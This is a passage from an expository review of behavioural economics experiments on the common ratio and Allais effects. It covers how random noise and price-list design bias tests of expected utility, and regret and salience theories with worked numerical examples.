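| 0.2 | −$1.29 ($6.40) | −$1.14 ($6.34) | $0.14 ($4.45) |
| 0.5 | $0.04 ($8.54) | −$1.22 ($8.63) | −$2.05 ($6.49) |
| 0.8 | $1.00 ($7.84) | −$0.60 ($8.19) | −$1.26 ($6.47) |
| 0.9 | −$1.47 ($6.36) | −$0.16 ($6.75) | −$2.03 ($5.37) |

Twelve of the fifteen differences are negative, and the largest positive one is a dollar. The predictions are a fair comparison because McGranaghan and colleagues fitted the theory to the same participants' sure-amount valuations. Participants valued a 10% chance of $30 at about $7 to $9, well above its average payout of $3, and a 90% chance at about $22 to $23, below its average payout of $27. So they seemed to distort probabilities in the familiar way, but they did not show the common ratio preference that the theory predicts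 from that distortion.

The experimenters also counted how many people's valuations leaned in each direction. Across both kinds of list, significantly more people leaned towards the common ratio effect in 5 of the 30 comparisons and towards its reverse in 11, with no significant difference in the other 14. McGranaghan and colleagues concluded that there was no systematic common ratio preference. But all 5 comparisons that favoured the effect had a p of at least 0.5, and four of them had the smallest r, which puts them fairly close to Kahneman and Tversky's question (p = 0.8, r = 0.25).

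The same participants later answered ordinary paired choices, which made up 120 small experiments with different prizes and probabilities. The common ratio pattern was significantly more frequent than its reverse in 20 of them, all with p at 0.8 or 0.9. The reverse was significantly more frequent in 11, all with p at 0.2 or 0.5. Researchers who tested only gambles with a high chance of winning would have found either the common ratio effect or no significant difference.

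McGranaghan and colleagues then asked what predicted an individual's answers. People whose valuations leaned towards the common ratio effect were more likely to show it in their choices, so the valuations do capture something real. The distance between the amounts on offer and a person's point of indifference also mattered, as the noise account predicts. But in the choices linked to the second set of lists, the influence of this distance was no longer distinguishable from zero once they corrected for measurement error in the valuations.

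Some choices do not fit the simplest noise account. One group of 79 people chose between $8 and an 80% chance of $30, and then between the same prizes with both probabilities multiplied by 0.4. Their average valuation of the gamble was about $19, so nearly all of them should have clearly preferred it, and equal noise in the two choices should have produced the reverse of the common ratio pattern more often than the pattern itself. Instead, 16.5% showed the common ratio pattern and 1.3% its reverse. McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge that their data are inconsistent with expected utility plus equal, independent noise. They use that model to show what noise could do, and their results do not depend on the model being correct.

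### Noise in the lottery or in the utility function

Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept the calculation of the bias but question the model of noise it assumes. In the derivation above, the chooser calculates the expected utility of each lottery and then adds a random error to it. The error does not depend on the probabilities, so it is larger relative to the expected utilities when the probabilities are small.

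Her tastes might vary instead. On a given day she may care a little more or less about $3,000, so that the utility of a prize x is u(x) + e(x), where e(x) is random. She then chooses A over B when

u(x) + e(x) > p·[u(y) + e(y)]

Multiplying both sides by r gives the condition for choosing C over D. The noise is also multiplied by r, so she chooses A and C equally often, however the errors are distributed. If she chooses A 88% of the time, she also chooses C 88% of the time. If her tastes vary independently between the two questions, she switches from A to D in about 10.5% of pairs and from B to C in about 10.5%. Under this model, any fall in the share of safe choices is evidence against expected utility.

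Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer this second model, which the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed in 2006, because its chooser obeys expected utility at every moment, whereas a chooser with an error added to each lottery's utility almost never does. In their example of the model with errors, $10 has utility 8, $30 has utility 12, and each lottery's error is between −1 and 1. The chooser never takes a sure $10 over a 90% chance of $30, because the expected utilities differ by 2.8 and the errors can offset a gap of at most 2. Multiplying both probabilities by 0.25 reduces the gap to 0.7, and she then chooses the lottery with the smaller prize 21% of the time. Errors of this kind can even make her choose a lottery that is worse in every respect.

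That last point is less damaging than it seems, because Dembo, Kariv and colleagues found that people sometimes do choose a plainly worse lottery. A model in which only tastes vary doesn't allow such choices, so it can't fully describe the noise either. Real choices probably contain both kinds of noise, in proportions that may differ between experiments.

### Biases in the valuation test

The valuation test also needs assumptions about noise, because random errors can change average valuations even when preferences stay the same. For example, if a chooser's utility for an amount is its square root, a 50% chance of $64 has an expected utility of 4, so its true certainty equivalent is $16. If errors raise or lower her utility by 1, she states $25 or $9, which average $17. When both probabilities are halved, she states the amount for which a 50% chance is as good as a 25% chance of $64. Without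 errors, she would still state $16. But an error of the same size now shifts the utility of the stated amount by 2, so she states $36 or $4, which average $20, $3 more than before.

McGranaghan and colleagues had described this bias in their appendix. It pushes the result towards a common ratio preference for someone with a utility curve of this shape, which most economists assume. The experiment mostly gave differences in the opposite direction, so the bias can't explain the missing effect for such people. It could if the curve bent the other way, and the prospect theory model that McGranaghan and colleagues fitted to their own data did give a curve bending slightly that way.

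Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove a more general version: with a suitable utility curve and suitable noise, an expected-utility chooser can produce any pair of positive average valuations. Counting the people whose first valuation is higher avoids the problem of curvature, but the result depends on how the two errors are related. If the error in the second valuation is usually a little below the error in the first, but occasionally far above it, the first valuation will be higher most of the time. This can happen even when each error is symmetric around zero on its own. With such correlations, the share of people with a higher first valuation can take any value between 0 and 1. These proofs establish that the test could mislead, but not that the errors in the 2024 experiment had the required form.

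### Weak and strong tests

Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore return to choices and distinguish two tests. The weak paired choice test checks whether people choose A and C equally often. The strong test checks whether a majority chooses A exactly when a majority chooses C. An expected-utility chooser with d = 2 fails the weak test, because 88% and 62% differ, but passes the strong test, because both are above 50%. The strong test works for both models of noise described above, and for any other in which errors are as likely to raise as to lower the amount at which the chooser is indifferent.

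When they applied the tests to the 143 experiments that Blavatskyy and colleagues had compiled, the share choosing A was higher than the share choosing C in 79% of them. The majority switched from the safer option to the riskier one in 41% and in the opposite direction in 7%. In the 2024 choice data, the corresponding figures for the strong test were both 10%. By this standard, the older literature contains a good deal of evidence for the effect, but the newer experiment shows no sign that it is more common than its reverse.

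The strong test is better at avoiding false positives for a single noisy chooser than for a group. Suppose that 60% of people have d = 2 and the other 40% strongly prefer the gamble, with d = −8. Everyone obeys expected utility and has the same amount of noise, and r is 0.25. The first group choose A 88% of the time and C 62% of the time. The second almost never choose A, but choose C 12% of the time because the options in the scaled-down question are closer in expected utility. Overall, 53% choose A and 42% choose C, so the strong test indicates a common ratio effect even though nobody has one. Most of the 143 experiments asked each person each question once, so some of the 41% could be false positives of this kind, especially those near the 50% line.

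McGranaghan and colleagues avoid such false alarms by rejecting expected utility only when no mixture of tastes and errors of the kind described earlier could explain the two shares. This permissive standard will almost always miss a real effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a prospect theory chooser who decides between a 20% chance of $12 and a 10% chance of $30, and also answers the version of the question in which the $12 is certain. In 10,000 simulated data sets, the permissive standard detected the violation 3 times and the strong test detected it 9,727 times. The simulated data all came from one set of preferences, the situation that suits the strong test best.

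In another of their simulations, which bears on the 10% figure, a prospect theory chooser without any noise showed the common ratio effect in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The combinations covered whole-dollar prizes from $1 to $10 and every value of p and r from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. In most of them, one option was so much better that no plausible distortion of the probabilities could reverse the choice. So an experimenter who asks about a wide range of prizes and probabilities should expect to find the effect in about a tenth of the questions, even if everyone has a common ratio preference. But the simulated chooser never showed the reverse effect, which was as frequent as the standard one in the 2024 data. The simulation can therefore explain why the standard effect was rare in those data, but not why the reverse effect was equally common.

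### Repeated choices and response times

The most direct way to deal with noise is to ask each person the same question many times. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues did this with 115 students at the University of Zurich in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*. Each student answered 18 questions 11 times and received the outcome of one of these 198 choices. On the questions that tested the two effects, students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases.

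Even a clear majority across 11 answers does not prove a preference if the noise is lopsided, so the experimenters also recorded how long each choice took. People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. Let P(A) be the share of trials in which a student chose A, and F_A(t) the share of those A choices that took no longer than t seconds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues infer a preference for A over B if

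P(A)·F_A(t) ≥ P(B)·F_B(t) for every t

with a strict inequality for at least some t. In words, whatever time limit we impose, the student must have chosen A within it at least as often as B. When this holds, every model in a very broad class that fits the data gives A the higher utility, whatever the shape of the utility function or the noise. When it fails, the method gives no verdict. One student, for example, took the riskier option in 6 of 11 trials of a scaled-down question. A simple majority rule would have counted that as a switch, but the timing did not support it.

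The method inferred a preference in 89% of cases. The table shows the share of students inferred to prefer the riskier option in the three common ratio questions, among the 94 to 97 students for whom the method could infer both preferences. Prizes are in Swiss francs.

| Original question | Probabilities multiplied by | Preferred riskier option before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 for sure or 80% chance of 21 | 0.25 | 9% | 61% |
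| 19 for sure or 72% chance of 27 | 0.25 | 12% | 65% |
| 11 for sure or 85% chance of 14 | 0.20 | 14% | 52% |

In two of the three common consequence questions, the share choosing the riskier option also rose significantly, though by less, from 37% to 52% and from 34% to 53%. The third question showed no significant shift.

These are the hardest results to attribute to noise, because the conclusion does not require errors to be symmetric or equal in size. It does depend on the link between response times and strength of preference, and on the assumption that a student's preferences stay the same through 11 repetitions. The three common ratio questions were also close to the classic ones, with a sure amount between 92% and 98% of the gamble's average payout and r of 0.25 or less. The experiment therefore shows that many people have a genuine common ratio preference in this region, but it does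 not show how far the region extends.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that McGranaghan and colleagues may have missed the effect because valuation errors are not symmetric. If errors in choice were symmetric, the timing condition would always hold, but it failed in about 11% of cases here and in 23% to 43% in three other data sets. Because these figures are about choices, they make asymmetric valuation errors more plausible but don't establish them. The Zurich data also give some support to the idea that noise matters more after scaling, since the method gave a result for 93% of the questions with a sure option and 86% of the scaled-down ones. However, the experimenters think that sure amounts may simply be easier to evaluate.

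### What the two sides agree on

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explicitly agree with McGranaghan and colleagues that the earlier evidence, a fall in the share of safe choices, does not by itself show a violation of expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid agree if the noise attaches to each lottery, and they also agree that the effect depends on where researchers look for it.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, have since found the effect with their own method, collecting valuations from 2,102 people at 20 combinations of p and r. The average valuations showed a common ratio preference that grew as r fell and disappeared at the two largest values of r. Paired choices gave the same average results, after the researchers had used pilot data to select questions in which the biases from noise would roughly cancel. They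 estimate that about half of the variation in valuations came from real differences between people and the rest from noise. Near the classic questions, then, choices, valuations and response times are all evidence of a real preference. Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Subproportionality and Risk-Tolerance/Risk-Aversion Properties*, plan to locate its boundaries more precisely by collecting valuations at nine values of p and 21 of r.

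The remaining disagreement is partly about the purpose of an experiment. Researchers who want to know how widely a theory holds have reason to use many different lotteries, as McGranaghan and colleagues did. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that researchers might instead ask whether people show the effect for any lotteries at all. A choice question can reveal the effect only if the sure amount is close to a person's indifference point, which differs from person to person. Valuations have an advantage because each participant states her own indifference point.

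The two sides also disagree about which measure to trust when choices and valuations conflict. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, estimate that people tend to be more cautious in choices than in valuations when they compare a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, but find no consistent difference when they compare two such gambles. The first question of a common ratio pair compares a sure amount with a gamble, and the second compares two gambles. This pattern alone would therefore make the effect stronger in choices than in valuations, and we could not tell from it which of the two reflects what people prefer.

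## Price lists, ranges of amounts and the utility people appear to have

Price lists are the standard way for economists to measure attitudes to risk, and McGranaghan and colleagues used them for their valuations. The researcher chooses the amounts in the rows, and those amounts affect the answer.

### From a list of rows to a utility curve

Suppose we use a seven-row list to find someone's certainty equivalent for an even chance of $100 or nothing. She takes the sure amount in the top rows, where it is large, and at some point switches to the gamble. The last column shows the same person switching one row earlier.

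| Row | Sure amount | Original answers | Switching one row earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $75 | Sure amount | Sure amount |
| b | $65 | Sure amount | Sure amount |
| c | $55 | Sure amount | Sure amount |
| d | $45 | Sure amount | Gamble |
| e | $35 | Gamble | Gamble |
| f | $25 | Gamble | Gamble |
| g | $15 | Gamble | Gamble |

Her original answers put the certainty equivalent between $35 and $45, and we take the midpoint, $40. As in the first section's example, $40 then has utility 0.5 on a scale from 0 for $0 to 1 for $100. A straight line between those two points would give it a utility of 0.4. Her curve therefore bends above the line, which indicates that she is risk-averse, meaning she values a gamble at less than its average payout. If she switches one row earlier, her certainty equivalent is $50, the average payout. That point is on the straight line, so she looks risk-neutral.

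Researchers often assume that the utility curve has the form u(x) = (x/100)^a and estimate a from the answers. The original answers give an a of about 0.76, and the earlier switch gives exactly 1. The first curve predicts that she would value a 25% chance of $100 at $16, and the second predicts $25. This difference comes from a single row, so anything that moves people up or down the list by a row matters.

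### The pull towards the middle

People tend to switch near the middle of a list, whatever amounts are there. *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters* (Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on this tendency with 550 people, who each completed up to 64 seven-row lists. One gamble offered a 10% chance of $100 and a 90% chance of $50, an average of $55. Every participant saw sure amounts from $57.00 in the top row to $53.60 in the bottom row, but the rows between had five versions. One version spaced the amounts evenly, with about $55.30 in the middle row, two raised the intermediate amounts, and two lowered them. A person who always switches at the middle row would look risk-seeking with the raised amounts and risk-averse with the lowered ones.

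Beauchamp and colleagues first fitted a standard prospect theory model, and the results depended on which version of the price list people had seen. The lower the intermediate amounts, the more sharply the utility curve for gains appeared to bend. The lists also affected estimates of loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than one likes equal gains. Participants who saw the version with amounts closest to zero seemed to have almost no loss aversion.

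They then added a term for the row to the model. In row i, a person takes the alternative over the gamble if

[U(alternative) − U(gamble)]/σ + cᵢ > ε

where ε is random noise and σ sets the scale of utility relative to the noise. The estimated cᵢ was positive in the top rows, close to zero in the middle and negative at the bottom, so it pushed people towards switching halfway down. The difference in appeal between the middle and the outer rows was worth 17% to 23% of the gambles' monetary value. With this term included, the estimates of curvature and loss aversion were similar in all five versions.

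The correction depends on an assumption, because every list has a middle and we can't observe how people would answer without one. Beauchamp and colleagues assumed that the seven row terms add up to zero, so that the list favours neither option on average. The computer also filled in the remaining rows once a participant had marked her switching point, which may have exaggerated the pull towards the middle. Some of that pull may come from random choice rather than a preference for the middle, because rows picked at random average out to the middle of the list.

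### Judging amounts against each other

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum found a similar effect much earlier, in *Violations of Monotonicity and Contextual Effects in Choice-Based Certainty Equivalents* (1992). He kept the largest and smallest sure amounts the same and changed the distribution of those in between. People gave gambles lower certainty equivalents when most of the amounts were small than when most were large. Their choices between gambles and money also implied higher values for some gambles than for plainly better ones. People had not made this error when they chose directly between such gambles, which fits Andreoni and Sprenger's suspicion about their own students' mistakes.

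One explanation is that people have only a vague idea of what a gamble is worth and judge each amount by comparing it with the others. Stewart, Chater and colleagues (2003), in *Prospect Relativity*, took this idea from research on hearing. In a 1954 experiment by Garner, people judged whether tones were more or less than half as loud as a 90-decibel reference. Those who heard tones of 55 to 65 decibels put the halfway point at about 60, and those who heard tones of 75 to 85 decibels put it at about 80.

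In the equivalent test with money, 14 students first stated their certainty equivalents for 20 gambles, such as a 60% chance of £400. Another 16 students then chose the closest value from four options. For half of them, all four options were below the first group's average, and for the other half, all were above it. The low options for the £400 gamble were £60, £80, £100 and £120.

If valuations are fixed, students offered the low options should choose the highest one whenever their valuation is above the midpoint between the top two, and students offered the high options should choose the lowest one whenever their valuation is below the midpoint between the bottom two. Every possible valuation meets at least one of these conditions, so the shares of students making these two choices should add up to at least 100%. Instead, both shares were significantly below 50%, and the students spread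 their answers over the four positions in much the same way whether the options were low or high. In a second experiment, each person saw a mixture of low and high sets. Both shares were again below 50%, although people now favoured the options closest to the first group's average.

The options may have been too far from some students' own valuations. To address this, Reimers, Stewart and Chater, in *Choice set options affect the valuation of risky prospects*, first asked 30 students for their valuations, then set the options just above or just below them. With the low options, the students chose one of the bottom three 56% of the time. A student with a valuation that low should choose the lowest option when all four are high, but students did so only 36% of the time. Random error in the valuations can't explain the gap, because it would affect both figures equally. Choosing at random among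 the four options could, because it would produce 75% and 25%, but only if at least 40% of the answers were random. That seems too many for students whose own valuations had almost always risen with the prize and the chance of winning.

### Decision by sampling

In these experiments the competing amounts were on the page. A theory called decision by sampling extends the idea to amounts that people remember. It gives an amount no fixed utility. Instead, a person compares it with a sample of other amounts from memory or from the current question, and its value is the share of comparisons it wins:

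s(x) = (number of amounts in the sample that x beats) / (number of amounts in the sample)

For example, $10 is larger than three of the four amounts $2, $5, $8 and $15, so its value among them is 3/4. Among $2, $15, $19 and $25, it is larger than only one, so its value is 1/4. The theory also gives a reason why utility curves usually flatten as amounts rise. Small payments are more common in everyday life than large ones, so more remembered amounts fall between £100 and £200 than between £900 and £1,000.

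An experimenter should therefore be able to change the shape of the utility curve by changing the amounts in the questions. Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, tested this with 41 students, who made about 150 choices between a safer and a riskier gamble. One group saw prizes of £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500. The other saw £10, £310, £410, £460, £490 and £500. The chances of winning ranged from 20% to 100% in both groups.

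To estimate the utilities, Stewart and colleagues fitted a version of the random choice rule described in the first section. If the safer gamble gives a chance q of winning y and the riskier one a chance p of winning x,

odds of choosing the safer gamble = b × [q·u(y) / (p·u(x))]^γ

where b is a general leaning towards safe or risky options and γ is the chooser's consistency. The curve flattened as amounts rose for the group that saw mostly small prizes, and steepened for the group that saw mostly large ones. The first group even appeared to value £200 more highly than the second group valued £310. In two further experiments, evenly spaced prizes produced a roughly straight line. Stewart and colleagues concluded that the shape of a utility curve belongs partly to the choice environment and not just to the person.

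### A joint re-examination

Researchers from psychology and economics with different views of the theory, including Stewart, later worked together to re-examine the effect. In *Re-examining how utility and weighting functions get their shapes*, Alempaki, Canic and colleagues ran 14 new experiments and reanalysed five of the originals, with 1,880 participants in total. The effect appeared in seven of the eight experiments that closely followed the original design. Across all 19 experiments, the average difference between the two utility curves (or, in some experiments, between two probability weighting curves) was 0.17, on a scale where the largest prize has utility 1.

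In four of the new experiments, however, each participant answered both sets of questions mixed together, with nothing to show which set a question came from. Each person saw only one distribution of amounts, so decision by sampling predicts a single curve. When the researchers fitted a separate curve to each set, the curves still differed by 0.13, compared with 0.19 when different people had answered the two sets. Most of the effect therefore seemed to come from fitting curves to different questions.

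They also compared choices directly, without fitting a model, on the twenty questions that appeared in both the set with mostly small prizes and the set with evenly spaced ones. One question offered a choice between an 80% chance of £100 and a 20% chance of £500. Decision by sampling predicts more safe choices when most of the other prizes are small, because £100 then outranks several of them. But people who saw mostly small prizes chose the safer gamble slightly less often, with odds 0.90 times those in the other group.

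Simulations suggested how the fitted curves could differ even when preferences do not. Alempaki and colleagues created 200 artificial choosers with the same utility function, u(x) = x^0.9, and fitted curves to their choices. When the noise was the same size in every question, the fitted curves were close to the true one for both sets of prizes. When the noise grew with the gap between the prizes in a question, the fitted curves differed in the same way as the real participants' curves. The fitted equation assumes that choices are equally consistent in all questions, so variation in consistency changes the estimated utilities. The curves differed in a similar way when the simulated choosers were cautious in a few high-stakes questions.

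The simulations don't prove that real people have noise of this kind, and Alempaki and colleagues present it only as a plausible cause. They add that a correct model would in principle remove the problem, but that "the right model may be an elusive creature". Using a fitted curve to predict choices among other amounts is equally difficult in practice whether the curve moved because the person changed or because the model was wrong.

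Other evidence that past amounts affect choices does not depend on fitted curves. Stewart and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which people chose between a 30% chance of 100 points and a 40% chance of 75 points. Most preferred the 40% chance when earlier questions had used widely spaced amounts and closely spaced probabilities, but most preferred the 30% chance when the spacing was reversed.

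Two experiments on probability distortion, one with 481 people online and the other with 100 in a laboratory, also used identical questions. Each person made 210 choices between a fixed 5 points or dollars and a lottery. Some saw lotteries with 21 prizes and 5 probabilities, and the rest saw 5 prizes and 21 probabilities, over the same ranges. People who saw 21 prizes underweighted high probabilities and overweighted low ones, as prospect theory predicts, while those who saw 21 probabilities weighted them almost accurately. The curvature of utility did not differ significantly between the groups.

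The difference in probability weighting remained when the researchers fitted the model only to the 25 lotteries that both groups had seen, so it can't have come from fitting the model to different questions. The difference was absent at the start and had become reliable by about the 85th choice, which suggests that people adapted to the questions as they went along, although the weights are estimates from a fitted model.

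### When only one row counts

Another possible explanation for price-list effects is the way researchers pay people. Paying for every row would be expensive, so they usually pick one row at random and carry out the participant's choice in it. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, tested whether this payment method affects choices. They recruited 571 people online. Some answered a single question, a choice between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4. Others saw the same choice in row 11 of a 26-row list, in which the chance of $4 fell from 100% to 50% in steps of two percentage points.

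When the choice was presented outside the list, 23% chose the gamble, compared with 45% when it was in the list. In another version, the experimenters halved all the chances of winning, so that neither option in row 11 was certain. In that version, 30% chose the riskier option outside the list and 38% chose it in the list, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Freeman and colleagues explain the result with a two-row list. Suppose a woman prefers a 90% chance of $4 to a sure $3, but prefers the sure $3 to an 80% chance of $4. In the first row, she takes the 90% gamble over the $3. In the second row, she chooses between the $3 and the 80% gamble. The experimenter will pick one of the two rows at random and pay her according to her choice in that row. The table shows her overall chances.

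| Choice in the second row | Wins $4 | Wins $3 | Wins nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 for certain | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 80% chance of $4 | 85% | 0% | 15% |

Because of her choice in the first row, she may leave with nothing even if she takes the $3 in the second. The payment rule has mixed both of her second-row options with the 90% gamble. If she obeys the independence axiom, this mixing makes no difference and she still takes the $3. If she shows the certainty effect, she may switch to the second row's gamble because the $3 is no longer certain.

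A price list therefore reveals true certainty equivalents only if people obey independence or treat each row as a separate decision. This is a problem when researchers use lists to test independence. Taken at face value, the answers in Freeman and colleagues' lists showed a slight reverse common ratio effect, while answers to the single questions leaned towards the standard effect, but not significantly. The same payment rule may have weakened the common ratio preference in other valuation tests.

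People's tendency to switch near the middle of a list is a competing explanation. Row 11 is above the middle of a 26-row list, so people with this tendency would still be choosing the gamble there. That should happen in both lists, but the share choosing the gamble rose by 22 percentage points in the list with a sure option and by only 8 in the other. The tendency could explain the 8 points and perhaps a similar part of the 22. The payment rule would then explain the rest.

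### How much noise can explain

Both explanations assume that a gap between choices and valuations needs a systematic cause. O'Donoghue and colleagues asked how large a gap random errors alone could produce if preferences were fixed. In their model, each person has one true certainty equivalent for a gamble. When she chooses between the gamble and a sure amount, she acts as if her certainty equivalent were a little higher or lower, and when she states a valuation, she makes a separate error. Errors are equally likely in either direction but may be larger in one task than in the other.

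Suppose a person's true certainty equivalent for a gamble is $18, and she is offered a sure $20 instead. If her errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $1 in valuations, she will choose the $20 about 69% of the time but value the gamble below $20 about 98% of the time. She seems more willing to take risks in choices than in valuations, although her preference is the same in both.

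As in the strong test described earlier, fixed preferences require only that one person's two figures be on the same side of 50%. A group of people with different preferences can produce an even wider range of results. Even under O'Donoghue and colleagues' strictest assumptions, fixed preferences are compatible with half of all possible combinations of the two shares.

They applied this standard to 323 earlier experiments and to 424 comparisons from McGranaghan and colleagues' data. Some of the earlier experiments studied preference reversals, in which people choose a likely but modest prize over an unlikely large one and then put a higher price on the large one. In roughly 70% to 80% of all these experiments, more people favoured the safer option when choosing than when valuing, which researchers had taken as evidence that preferences depend on how one asks. But under the strictest assumptions,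 only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the newer comparisons differed significantly from what fixed preferences allow.

Freeman and colleagues' main result also passes this test. The share of people choosing the safer option was 77% outside the list and 55% in it, both above 50%. Noise alone could produce the drop if people answer lists less consistently than single questions. But O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate the opposite pattern in McGranaghan and colleagues' data, where choices are noisier than valuations if preferences are fixed. So noise could explain the 22-point difference, but only under an assumption that the best available data don't support.

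A test that allows half of all possible results will miss many real changes in preference. McGranaghan and colleagues had collected choices and valuations from the same people, which made a stricter test possible. O'Donoghue and colleagues divided these data into 84 groups of related questions and assumed that preferences and errors were normally distributed. They rejected fixed preferences in about 80% of the groups, although some rejections could mean that the assumption of normality was wrong.

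Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half. As the previous section described, people tended to be more cautious in choices when the options were a sure amount and a gamble with two outcomes. When the gamble had three outcomes, they tended to be more cautious in valuations. A researcher therefore can't make price-list valuations match choices by adjusting every list for caution by the same amount.

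## Theories in which an option's value depends on the alternatives, and their tests

Random errors and the layout of a price list can make choices and valuations disagree even when preferences are fixed. Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, and salience theory, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer presented in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk* (2010), predict such disagreements even when people make no mistakes. In both theories, people value each option by comparing it with the alternatives.

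### Comparing payoffs state by state

In both theories, the chooser lists the possible states, meaning the combinations of payoffs the two options could give. She compares the payoffs in each state, gives extra weight to states with a large contrast, and chooses the option that the weighted comparisons favor overall.

In regret theory, she expects to regret choosing X if Y would have paid more, and to be glad if Y would have paid less. Let X pay x₁ and Y pay y₁ in state 1, which has probability p₁, and so on. She chooses X if

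p₁·Q[u(x₁) − u(y₁)] + p₂·Q[u(x₂) − u(y₂)] + … + pₙ·Q[u(xₙ) − u(yₙ)] > 0

The function Q combines the difference in utility with the regret or gladness it would bring. If Q only multiplied each difference by a constant, regret theory would be equivalent to expected utility theory. Instead, Q grows faster than the difference, so one difference of 20 counts for more than two differences of 10 combined.

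In salience theory, she ranks the states by how much their payoffs stand out from each other. Bordalo and colleagues suggest measuring the contrast between payoffs x and y as

|x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ)

where θ is a small positive number. Under this measure, $100 stands out more against nothing than $2,500 does against $2,400, although the gap is $100 in both cases. The chooser takes X if

δ^k₁·p₁·[v(x₁) − v(y₁)] + … + δ^kₙ·pₙ·[v(xₙ) − v(yₙ)] > 0

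where v is the value of a payoff and k is the state's rank, starting from 0 for the largest contrast. The number δ is at most 1. At δ = 1 the rule is again expected utility, and at lower values she increasingly neglects the less striking states.

Either rule can lead to preferences that run in circles. Suppose someone draws one of three tickets, and the options pay as follows.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
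|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| C | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Compared with B, A is $10 worse on two tickets and $20 better on the third. If the larger difference gets extra weight, she chooses A over B, and for the same reason B over C and C over A. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to these choices would be equal for all three options, although she has a definite preference in every pair. Bordalo and colleagues assume that people notice when options only rearrange the same payoffs, so they would not expect this cycle, but their theory allows others.

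### One Allais pair, worked twice

The example with a hundred numbered tickets in the first section shows how the two theories differ from prospect theory. In the first choice, L1 pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one, while L2 pays $2,400 for certain. In the second, L3 offers a 33% chance of $2,500 and L4 a 34% chance of $2,400. The Allais pattern is to choose L2 and then L3.

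Suppose a chooser has δ = 0.7, which Bordalo and colleagues use as a reference value, and values each payoff at its dollar amount. In the first choice, the most striking state is the one in which L1 pays nothing and L2 pays $2,400. It contributes −0.01 × 2,400 = −24. The next most striking state, in which L1 pays $100 more than L2, contributes 0.7 × 0.33 × 100 = 23.1. The total is −0.9, so the chooser takes the sure $2,400.

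If one ticket determines the payoffs of both L3 and L4, the second choice has the same two states with different payoffs, plus a third in which both options pay nothing. The total is again −0.9, so she takes L4 and there is no paradox.

Now suppose that L3 and L4 have separate draws. There are four states.

| L3 pays | L4 pays | Probability | Weight | Contribution to L3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
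| $2,500 | $0 | 21.78% | 1 | +544.5 |
| $0 | $2,400 | 22.78% | 0.7 | −382.7 |
| $2,500 | $2,400 | 11.22% | 0.49 | +5.5 |
| $0 | $0 | 44.22% | 0.343 | 0 |

The total is about +167, so she takes L3 and shows the Allais pattern. Much of this lead comes from using ranks, which give the second row 30% less weight than the first even though their contrasts are almost identical. Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that their main results also hold if the weights vary smoothly with the contrast. With equal weights on the first two rows and 0.7 on the third, she still takes L3, but the lead shrinks to about 6.

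Regret theory gives the same pattern. If utility equals money and Q squares each difference while keeping its sign, the total is negative in the first choice. In the second choice, it is negative with a single ticket but positive with separate draws.

In prospect theory, the chooser values each lottery on its own, so it makes no difference whether the payoffs are linked. In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) estimated typical parameters for people who fit this theory. With those parameters, the 1% chance of nothing in L1 gets a weight of about 11%. If $2,400 is worth 1, L1 is worth only 0.90, so the chooser takes the sure $2,400. In the second choice, the 33% and 34% chances get nearly equal weights, so the chooser picks L3 for its bigger prize (L3 is worth 0.356 and L4 0.355). This chooser therefore shows the Allais pattern whether the lotteries share one draw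 or have separate draws.

When Bordalo and colleagues gave people the version with linked payoffs, 80% chose consistently, 9% showed the Allais pattern and 11% showed the opposite one. When they described the payoffs as independent, 35% switched in the direction that salience theory predicts. The choices were hypothetical, and the difference could also arise because a table of linked payoffs makes it obvious that both options pay the same on 66 tickets, which people may then ignore. Kahneman and Tversky had already suggested that people edit out shared components before evaluating their options.

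### How many people fit each theory

Bruhin and colleagues ran a larger test with 283 participants, mostly students in Lausanne, and paid them according to their choices. The questions covered the common consequence effect, a variant of it with no sure amount, and the common ratio effect, at several prizes and probabilities. Every participant faced each pair of lotteries twice, once with independent payoffs and once with dependent ones. Each lottery's probabilities stayed the same, so only the relationship between the two lotteries' payoffs changed.

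Participants showed the Allais pattern in 28.3% of possible cases with independent payoffs and 16.9% with dependent payoffs. The opposite pattern was much rarer, and its frequency was the same in both conditions. After subtracting that frequency, Bruhin and colleagues found that the paradox was about 2.1 times as frequent with independent payoffs as with dependent ones. This subtraction does not remove the bias caused by noise (see the section on random choice). But if an expected-utility chooser's noise is the same in both conditions, the bias is too, so noise of that kind can't explain the gap.

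The display explains some of the gap. The ratio was 2.8 among the half of participants who saw independent lotteries side by side and dependent ones in a table of states, and 1.6 among the half who saw a table in both conditions. The gap was also smaller for the common ratio effect, where it was just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.052). Correlation therefore explains the common ratio experiments discussed earlier less well than it explains the ticket example.

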